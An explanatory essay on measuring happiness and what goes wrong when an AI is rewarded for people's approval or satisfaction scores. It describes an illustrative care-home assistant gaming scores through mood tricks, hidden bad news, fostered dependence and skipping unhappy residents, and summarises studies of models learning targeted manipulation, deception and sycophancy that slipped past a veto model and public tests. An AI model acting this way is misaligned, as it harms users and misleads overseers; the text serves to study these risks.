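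### Question order, mood and the weather

Answers can depend on what people were thinking about just beforehand. Gallup asked 500 randomly chosen people political questions before the ladder question, and asked another 500 no political questions. The political questions lowered the average answer by 0.67 of a step. *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton 2011) calculated that this kind of effect is much larger than that of even the worst of the crisis, and found that it lasted deep into the interview. Gallup largely removed it by asking people before the ladder question whether they were satisfied with their personal lives that day, which turned their attention away from politics.

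Psychologists long thought that a passing mood could distort people's answers in a similar way. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported two small experiments. In one, 61 students described a happy or a sad event before rating their lives. In the other, the researchers interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Apparently, people who had been reminded of the rain blamed it for their low mood and no longer took the mood as a sign that their lives were going badly.

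These findings have held up poorly. Nine later attempts to reproduce the effect of mood, with between 118 and 401 participants each, mostly found nothing significant, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than the original. Surveys of more than a million Americans over five years found no relation between most kinds of daily weather and life satisfaction. But German surveys found higher satisfaction on exceptionally sunny days, and an Australian study estimated that day-to-day weather matters about as much as acquiring a mild disability. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a large Chinese study that found slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days. Weather may have some effect, but a survey that runs for months will average most of it out.

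Question order is a more serious problem because it pushes everyone's answer the same way, which a larger sample can't correct. But in the one-hour test Lucas describes, the questions in between made little difference to the second answer. The OECD still recommends putting wellbeing questions near the start, after neutral ones about age or household, and never straight after questions about income, politics or discrimination. It also recommends using the same words in the same order in every survey, and reporting whether people answered by telephone, in person or online, because they give higher scores by telephone than in person and usually lower ones online.

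### Adaptation and shifting scales

People often drift back towards their earlier ratings after their circumstances change, which psychologists call adaptation. Krueger and Schkade note that average life satisfaction in many countries changed little over four decades of rising incomes, and that the effect of a rise in a person's income is mainly temporary. But adaptation is often incomplete. According to *Charting the internal landscape*, divorce, redundancy and disability can reduce satisfaction for a long time, even though circumstances generally matter less than people assume.

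A return to the old score is ambiguous. Suppose a woman rates her life at 7, loses the use of her legs, drops to 4, and is back at 7 two years later. She may have found new pursuits and feel as good as she did before the accident. Or she may feel worse than she did then and now use 7 to mean "good, considering". In the second case her scale has shifted, and the score overstates her recovery.

One way to tell the difference is to ask her now how satisfied she was before the accident. If she says 9 but said 7 at the time, her scale has probably shifted, unless she remembers the past as better than it was. The OECD's longer questionnaire includes a similar question about life a year ago. Researchers can also have everyone rate the same fictional person's satisfaction and see who gives higher ratings. This works if everyone understands the description the same way.

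Groups may also differ in how they use a scale. In a 2016 draft of their work on happiness scales, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang tested whether happiness could follow a bell curve while disabled and non-disabled people translate it into answers in the same way. The data ruled out both being true. This doesn't prove that the two groups use the scale differently, since the bell curve assumption could be the false one, but researchers can't just assume that they use it alike.

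### Remembered and felt experience

In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer. When asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier later found that patients' memories of a colonoscopy mainly reflected its worst and final moments and depended little on how long it had lasted.

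Suppose, for illustration, that the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds of both trials and 6 for the last 30 seconds of the long one. Total pain is 8 × 60 = 480 in the short trial and 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 in the long one. A designer minimising pain as people feel it should choose the short trial, while one going by their memories should choose the long one.

In an explanation Lucas describes, such gaps arise because people report present feelings by attending to them and recent ones by recalling the event, but fall back on general beliefs for the distant past. Someone who thinks holidays are fun will therefore tend to remember enjoying hers. For this reason, the OECD recommends asking about feelings over the past 24 hours or less. Kahneman thought momentary reports came closer to an objective measure of happiness, but whether they are the better measure depends on the theory of wellbeing.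 A hedonist needs reports of momentary feelings, while someone who identifies wellbeing with life satisfaction wants the person's considered view of her life, which takes her memories into account.

### Are the answers only ranks?

A person who answers 8 is presumably happier than she was when she answered 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. If the numbers give only an order, like finishing places in a race, then averaging them may be meaningless. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) made this the most serious technical objection to happiness research.

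Suppose everyone in group A answers 2 on a three-point scale, while half of group B answer 1 and half answer 3. Replacing these labels with any other numbers in the same order preserves the ranking of the answers but can change the groups' averages.

| Labels for the three answers | Average of A | Average of B | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | B |
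| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | A |

A comparison holds under every relabelling only if one group does at least as well as the other at every step of the scale. Here neither group does, because all of A but only half of B reach the middle answer, while half of B and none of A reach the top one. Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions needed for a safe ranking.

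Economists often try to avoid the problem by assuming that a continuous, bell-shaped distribution of happiness lies behind the answers. Bond and Lang showed that this doesn't help unless both groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose hidden happiness h averages 6 in group A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5.5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 2. Nothing in the answers shows that h is the right scale. We could use e^(ch) instead, for any positive c, and everyone would keep the same rank. If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^(ch) is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), so a wider spread raises the average. Group B has the higher average when 5.5c + 2c² is greater than 6c + 0.5c², which is true whenever c is greater than 1/3.

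Bond and Lang used the same kind of transformation to show that several well-known conclusions depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. These include findings on whether men have become happier relative to women, and whether Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off areas, made people happier.

### In defence of averages

One reply is to compare medians. Stretching a scale changes how far apart people are but not who is in the middle, so medians keep their order. Chen, Oparina, Powdthavee and colleagues proposed this in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019). *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that many published results need no new calculation, because the usual models were already estimating medians, which researchers had read as means. But a median ignores how badly off the people at the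 bottom are. If the most miserable tenth of a population fall from 2 to 0, the median doesn't move. The OECD prefers means because a median with only eleven possible values often misses real changes.

The U-index, another measure in Krueger and Schkade's diaries, also avoids the problem. It records the share of the day during which a person's strongest feeling is a negative one. The index depends only on which feeling gets the highest rating, so it doesn't change if someone stretches the scale for all feelings alike. But it discards information about intensity, and its two-week reliability was only 0.50.

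Most defenders of averages argue instead that people treat the steps as roughly equal. According to *A Happy Probability* (2024), we should ask how close the answers are to a true measuring scale, since small departures may make no practical difference. In the bell-curve example with c = 1/3, each step counts about 1.4 times as much as the one below it, so the step from 9 to 10 counts about 20 times as much as the step from 0 to 1. Few people would say they use the scale that way.

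Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025). About 1,100 British and American adults rated their lives, then moved sliders to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them. The paper summarises each person's spacing as C, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, compared with about 0.3 for sliders placed at random, and 36% of those who passed the checks said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

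The same measure shows how fragile a particular comparison is. In the three-point example the averages tie, so even the slightest stretch of the scale puts one group ahead. Suppose instead that only 30% of group B answer 3 and the other 70% answer 1. Group A then leads by 2 to 1.6, and B can overtake it only if C is above 0.4, more than twice the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur found.

They then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some relabelling, but only 25% could if C stayed within the range they had found plausible. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of the statistically significant results on which the papers based their conclusions. An earlier reply, *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020), helps to explain why. Relabelling can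 reverse an effect only if the effect runs in different directions at different points on the scale. If unemployment makes low answers more common wherever we draw the line between low and high, no relabelling can make unemployment look good for people.

This is a strong reply, but it depends on people's own accounts of how they use numbers. Kaiser and Lepinteur checked it by having people rate their height from 0 to 10 and comparing the ratings with their actual heights, which gave a similar C of 0.14. But people can see how tall others are, so they may rate their height differently from their feelings. Kaiser and Oswald found that exits from jobs and homes fall almost in a straight line as satisfaction rises. This supports equal steps only if the chance of leaving is itself proportional to how bad people feel.

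*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that, under suitable conditions, researchers can use the usual regressions to tell whether something makes people happier or less happy, but still can't use them to rank whole groups by average happiness.

### From a research measure to a target

Self-report is good enough to establish that unemployment makes people less satisfied, or that one large group's answers have improved since last year, provided the wording and order of the questions stay the same. It is much worse for measuring how much one thing matters compared with another. Across nine studies, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that losing a job is as bad as losing between 2 and 5 units of log income, depending on which plausible spacing one assumes between points on the answer scale. In American data, the extra income needed to make up for unemployment ranged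 from about $186,000 to $312,000 a year.

A researcher can report the range, but an AI with a reward function has to act on some number within it. Suppose a plan would put one person out of work and raise three others' incomes by one log unit each (multiplying them by about 2.7). The plan is worth carrying out if a job counts for 2 units and harmful if it counts for 5.

Choosing by score also magnifies random error, even when everyone answers honestly. If an AI tries a different routine with each of a thousand people and then copies the routine of whoever gave the highest rating, that person is probably happier than most, but random error is also likely to have raised her rating. With a reliability of 0.6 and bell-shaped distributions, someone who scores 3 points above average is, on average, about 1.8 points above it. Asking more people doesn't remove this error, because the AI picks the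 highest rating instead of averaging them.

More careful measurement can reduce both problems. An AI that gains from changing the answers is harder to deal with, because the evidence that satisfaction scores predict divorce, resignation and suicide comes from surveys in which nobody was rewarded for high scores. Gallup accidentally moved the average by two-thirds of a step without making anyone's life better or worse. Statistics offices guard against this by fixing what comes before the question, but an AI that talks with someone all day controls much of what that person has been thinking about when the question is asked.

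## When the AI is rewarded for the answers

An AI that is rewarded for people's answers gets more reward from anything that raises the answers, whether or not it improves anyone's life. Suppose the care-home assistant asks each resident on Sunday evening how satisfied she is with her life, from 0 to 10, and its reward is the average answer. A resident's answer depends on how her life is going, but also on her mood at that moment, what she compares her life with, what she believes about it, and how she feels about whoever is asking. The average also depends on which residents answer. The assistant can influence all of these.

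| Route to a higher score | What the assistant might do | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the life | Help a resident make up with her daughter | The daughter starts visiting again |
| Lift the mood when the question comes | Serve cake and play old songs on Sunday evening | Scores are lower if someone asks on a Wednesday |
| Lower the person's standards | Tell her every day how badly other old people live | She rates a fictional person's life higher than she used to |
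| Deceive her about the facts | Hide a letter with bad news | Her score drops when she learns the truth |
| Foster gratitude or dependence | Remind her that nobody else has time for her | She sees fewer people, and gives lower scores when a stranger asks |
| Affect who answers | Ask the unhappiest residents while they are asleep | Answers are missing from people who used to give low scores |

Only the action in the top row is sure to improve her life. The cake does her a little good, and a hedonist would count it, but the pleasure lasts an hour, less than 1% of her waking week, and that is the only hour anyone measures. The action in the bottom row requires no contact with the person. It raises the average by removing the lowest scores, just as the deaths Hibbard warned about would.

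### Ten units of effort

Say the assistant has ten units of effort to spend each week. A unit spent on improving residents' lives adds 0.1 points to the average answer, and a unit spent on their Sunday mood adds 0.3. If it spends r units on improving lives and the rest on mood, the average rises by 0.1r + 0.3(10 − r) = 3 − 0.2r points, which is highest when r is zero. An assistant that maximises the average answer therefore gains 3 points without improving residents' lives, while one that spends all ten units on improving their lives gains 1 point. A manager who compared the two by their scores would wrongly keep the first.

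These numbers are invented, and the figure for mood may be too high. Most attempts to shift people's life satisfaction by changing their mood have had little or no effect. But the researchers in those experiments tried one or two tricks on strangers, whereas the assistant can try hundreds on people it knows well.

Effort spent on mood would probably also bring diminishing returns. If the first unit adds 0.3 points and each further unit adds 0.05 less than the one before, the fifth adds only 0.1, the same as a unit spent on real improvement. The assistant's best split is then four units on mood and six on residents' lives, which raises the average by 1.5 points, of which 0.6 are real. So the assistant does some useful work once the easy tricks run out, and a designer can get more useful work from it by blocking those tricks. A more capable assistant has more tricks to use up before it turns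 to the quarrel with the daughter.

All of this can happen without the assistant planning to deceive anyone, because training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high score. If the assistant happens to play old songs one Sunday and the scores go up, it will play them more often.

### Training on simulated approval

Companies usually ask chatbot users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and seldom ask how satisfied they are with life. A rating is a self-report about the interaction, so it is a step further from wellbeing than a report of life satisfaction. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what training on such ratings can do.

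The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then ran another round with the updated model. They did this in four settings.

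| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs | Encourage the plan, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket | Any reply that did not mention that the booking tool had failed | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about an action | A pleasant experience after the user tried something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
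| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The model raised its ratings in the booking setting by deceiving people about the facts. In the advice setting, it raised them by changing what people did, because users who had gone ahead and enjoyed themselves rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

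Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval. Background details implied that these users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the details did not describe anyone as gullible.

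Targeting earns a model more approval because a model that can tell users apart can please all of them, while one that treats them alike has to displease some. Targeting also makes the fault hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests may never include the cues that trigger the behaviour. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on public tests of flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

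One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round, up to three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful-looking conversations before they could enter the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model being trained stopped reporting failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler tactic. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained still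 learned to behave badly from borderline ones that passed.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but an AI asked whether it is serving people's wellbeing will probably say yes even when its advice is harmful.

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of. It shows what a model can learn if some people rate answers this way, but not how many people do. The researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They also tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than the shorter version, so slow manipulation remains largely untested.

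The small size of the model is less of a concern, because the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also point to some evidence from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

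### Training on real approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a trial with users of a working chatbot, in which the measure of success was "love" reactions to messages. The developers trained one version of the chatbot with a moderate weight on predicted love reactions and another with a heavy weight, then randomly assigned users to one of these or to the original. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy one. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

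The 28% rise in reactions might mean that people were getting better support, but the count alone can't show whether they were. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations for no good reason, perhaps because people are more inclined to send a heart in reply to a fond goodbye. If so, the chatbot had learned to prompt reactions when people were in a good mood.

A better-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, had seen by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

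OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 7 and a flattering one 6, while users give them 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher, by 6.8 to 6.6. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.7. The tipping point is 25%, and a developer who doesn't know this may cross it with a modest adjustment.

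OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it now says was wrong. The users' approval was unlikely to expose the problem, since people who are flattered by a model will tend to say they like it.

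This was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs-up signal may have been only a small part of the cause. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

OpenAI's promised remedies included testing for sycophancy and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That weighting should help with tricks that wear off, such as flattery that people tire of. It does less about the slower routes in the table, because over several months an AI has more time to lower someone's standards or make her dependent on it, which may raise her long-term satisfaction.

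### What flattery does to people

The evidence so far shows that flattery earns approval, but the flattery might be harmless, like telling a friend that you love her new haircut. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether it is harmless in advice about quarrels.

The researchers first found that 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. They then tested the models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

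These rates are for the specific models tested. The preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), dates the tests to between March and August 2025 and lists GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared.

The effect of sycophancy on people is less likely to go out of date. The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in all. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

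| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got the flattering version with those who got the critical one. In the live chat, they correspond to differences of about one point on a seven-point scale for belief in being right and half a point for willingness to make amends. The researchers also asked people who read about imagined disputes to write to the other person involved. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

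People nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. They described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Neither a neutral tone nor knowing that the advice came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgment, although people trusted AI advice less than advice they thought came from a human.

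The experiments had no neutral chatbot, which is an important gap because some of the difference may come from the critical version making people feel more guilty than they should. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, and some participants must have been in the right. But the experiments assigned people to chatbots at random, so both groups should have contained about the same number of people who were in the right. The difference between the groups came from the hidden instructions, not the merits of anyone's case.

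The same reply raised the rating and made an apology less likely, which is awkward for a designer. Whether this lowers wellbeing depends partly on the theory. A hedonist has to count the pleasure of feeling vindicated, while a theory that treats friendship as part of wellbeing would also count the damage to the relationship. Immediately after one conversation, the researchers asked people what they intended to do, so nobody knows how many friendships suffered.

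### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* looks for such harm in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They wanted to know how often an AI weakens people's hold on their own lives, and they began with a definition. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

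1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments are inauthentic to her values;
3. her actions are misaligned with her values.

An interaction with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves a person in any of these directions. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs come first. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express her position, and she might send it because she is short of time.

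The first two parts closely resemble Sumner's requirements that happiness be informed and autonomous. The third is new and covers cases where a person's beliefs and values are intact but someone else's words go out under her name. The definition doesn't count every change or loss of skill as harm. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a satellite navigator isn't disempowered, because she can still see her situation accurately and do what matters to her. Like Sumner's account, the definition depends on there being a fact about which values are really a person's own.

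Because a person's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, if a user with common symptoms fears that she has a rare disease and Claude confirms it without caveats, the potential for reality distortion is severe. If Claude instead points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, there is none.

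| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

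Claude rarely invented the distortion. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which users offered a theory, such as that family members and intelligence services were following them, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built on the theory and sought more validation. In the other two types, people asked Claude whether their partner was manipulative, or had it write messages that they apparently sent word for word. Most of these users were asking for what they got, so an AI can disempower people by giving them what they ask for, without steering them.

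### Approval before and after regret

To find out whether people like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so the difference isn't only because people rate personal advice more generously than help with code.

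Approval fell below the average when there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgment or taken an action that was out of line with her own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above the average when users had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it, and most of these users went on believing it.

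The evidence that people's ratings correct themselves once the consequences arrive is weaker than it looks. The researchers often identified distorted actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. The evidence also leaves out people who regretted a message but never returned to say so. This is an accidental case of the last route in the table, since the people with the worst experiences may be the least likely to answer.

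A person can mark an answer down for harm she has noticed, but not for a deception she still believes. Asking people again a month later would therefore help with messages they wish they hadn't sent, but it would do little for someone who is still convinced that her neighbours are spying on her and still grateful to the chatbot for confirming it.

The study can't show that distortion caused the approval. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who choose to rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The researchers looked only at Claude and saw each conversation in isolation, without knowing what the person did next. The model that rated the conversations came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

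The same limits apply to the finding that moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed.

More recent data are consistent with the idea that agreement pleases people, but don't prove it. Anthropic (2026) gave outside researchers access to summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In early results from a group at the University of Oxford, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Warmth may cheer people up, or cheerful people may bring out warmth in Claude.

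### Putting a judge between the user and the reward

Instead of training directly on users' ratings, developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. They can choose these people and tell them to value honesty and safety as well as helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this kind of model would give higher scores to disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, for example by asking Claude to make a moral judgment on the user's behalf. They generated 32 answers to each prompt, then checked how disempowering the highest-scoring answer was as they chose from more and more of the 32.

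Choosing from more answers optimises harder. If the preference model had favoured disempowering answers, as users apparently do, these should have become more common as the number of answers to choose from grew, but their frequency changed little. A preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness therefore seems safer than raw approval, but it does not reward the AI for giving fewer disempowering answers.

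The researchers suggest building empowerment into the reward. But their own grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with identical advice because one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best". An AI trained to satisfy that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

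## Measuring happiness in the brain

A brain scan doesn't depend on what a person says, so it might avoid some faults of self-report. Gratitude to the care-home assistant can lead a resident to answer 8 instead of 6, but she can't adjust her brain activity in the same way. If some quantity in the brain rose and fell with how good people feel, a designer could reward the AI for raising it. This measure would be most useful to hedonists, because it would capture pleasure but miss most of the goods on an objective list. Even hedonists would first have to find such a quantity, and then stop the AI from raising it in ways that leave people no better off.

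### Dopamine and opioids

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain mainly signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. When a thirsty monkey gets juice without warning, these neurons fire faster. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, they respond to the light and barely respond to the juice. A person could therefore enjoy a day of fully expected pleasures with little change in their dopamine signal. Marcus presumably put dopamine in his imaginary drip because it is popularly known as the brain's pleasure chemical.

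The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Dopamine matters mainly for wanting. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar water in their mouths. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review from Berridge's line of research, traces liking to a small, fragile circuit that does not include the large dopamine system. This may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

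*Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* places two "hotspots" for liking deep in the brain, in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. The main chemicals that act there are morphine-like opioids made by the brain. Opioids are therefore closer to being pleasure chemicals than dopamine is. But they increase liking only at particular sites, so a person's overall opioid level would reveal little about how much she is enjoying herself.

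An AI that earned reward for raising dopamine might leave people craving things they don't enjoy, or might not affect their mood at all. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment in which L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, didn't improve the mood of healthy volunteers. Rutledge (2016) later reported that, in a study of 30 people, L-DOPA made participants happier about small rewards. Dopamine may therefore affect how strongly people react to good events more than how happy they are overall.

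### The serotonin dispute

*Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023) traces the idea that a lack of serotonin might cause depression to the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen, who proposed it in 1967. The idea gained support because some antidepressants raise serotonin, and popular accounts came to describe serotonin levels as a measure of mood.

*The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) challenged this idea with an umbrella review, which mainly summarises earlier reviews. It covered serotonin and its breakdown products in body fluids, serotonin receptors and transporters in the brain, relevant genes, and experiments that lower serotonin. It found no convincing evidence that depressed people have less serotonin or less serotonin activity, or that a shortage causes depression.

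*A leaky umbrella has little value* replied that the review reported its data selectively and misread some of the pharmacology. Much of the argument is about tryptophan, an amino acid the body uses to make serotonin. Researchers can lower people's serotonin for a few hours by depriving them of tryptophan, then see whether their mood falls. According to *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, Moncrieff and colleagues included ten recent tryptophan studies of healthy volunteers but left out one that found an effect in people with major depression. It also objects that they mixed reviews with individual studies and didn't make clear how they chose the individual studies.

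The objection about selection is serious, because an effect limited to people prone to depression would be easy to miss in healthy volunteers. But the dispute is about whether the serotonin system plays a part in depression, while a designer needs a quantity that rises whenever anyone feels better. If lowering serotonin changes the mood of only some people, serotonin can't be that quantity, even if the critics are right about depression.

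### An equation for momentary happiness

Rutledge and colleagues didn't look for a happiness chemical. They asked how recent events combine to make someone feel happy at a given moment. They gave 26 people £20 each and put them in a brain scanner, where each made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were. By the end they had £28.51 on average, but they were no happier than when they started. This equation predicted their ratings better than their earnings did:

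Happiness(t) = w₀ + Σ γ^(t−j) × (w₁CRⱼ + w₂EVⱼ + w₃RPEⱼ)

The sum runs over every trial j up to the present one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value, or average payout, of a gamble. RPE is the prediction error, the actual payout minus EV. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so a win five trials ago counted about 8% as much as a win just now (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

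Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the fitted weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected value and 0.80 for prediction error, with happiness measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings. If a gamble pays R, it adds

0.35 × EV + 0.80 × (R − EV) = 0.80R − 0.45EV

to the score. Lowering the person's expectations by one unit therefore raises her score by 0.45 for the same payout. Someone who gets nothing from a gamble that could have won her £2 scores −0.45, while someone who gets nothing from a gamble that could have cost her £2 scores +0.45. If an AI lowered expectations by £1 before every gamble, the gains would accumulate to 0.45 / (1 − 0.61), or about 1.15 standard deviations, without anyone receiving an extra penny.

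Rutledge and colleagues suggest how an airline could use this. Suppose we treat an hour's delay like the loss of £1. An unexpected one-hour delay scores −0.80. If the airline first announces a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, passengers expect to lose three hours on average, and learning that the delay is only one hour brings the score to 0.35 × (−3) + 0.80 × 2 = +0.55. By this measure, the delayed passengers are happier than if there had been no delay.

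The warning makes them unhappy, with a score of −1.05, until the good news comes. Similarly, if the care-home assistant tells a resident that her daughter probably won't visit, she will be less happy during the week but happier on Sunday than she would have been otherwise. An assistant that can choose when to measure her happiness will measure it on Sunday.

### How far to trust the equation

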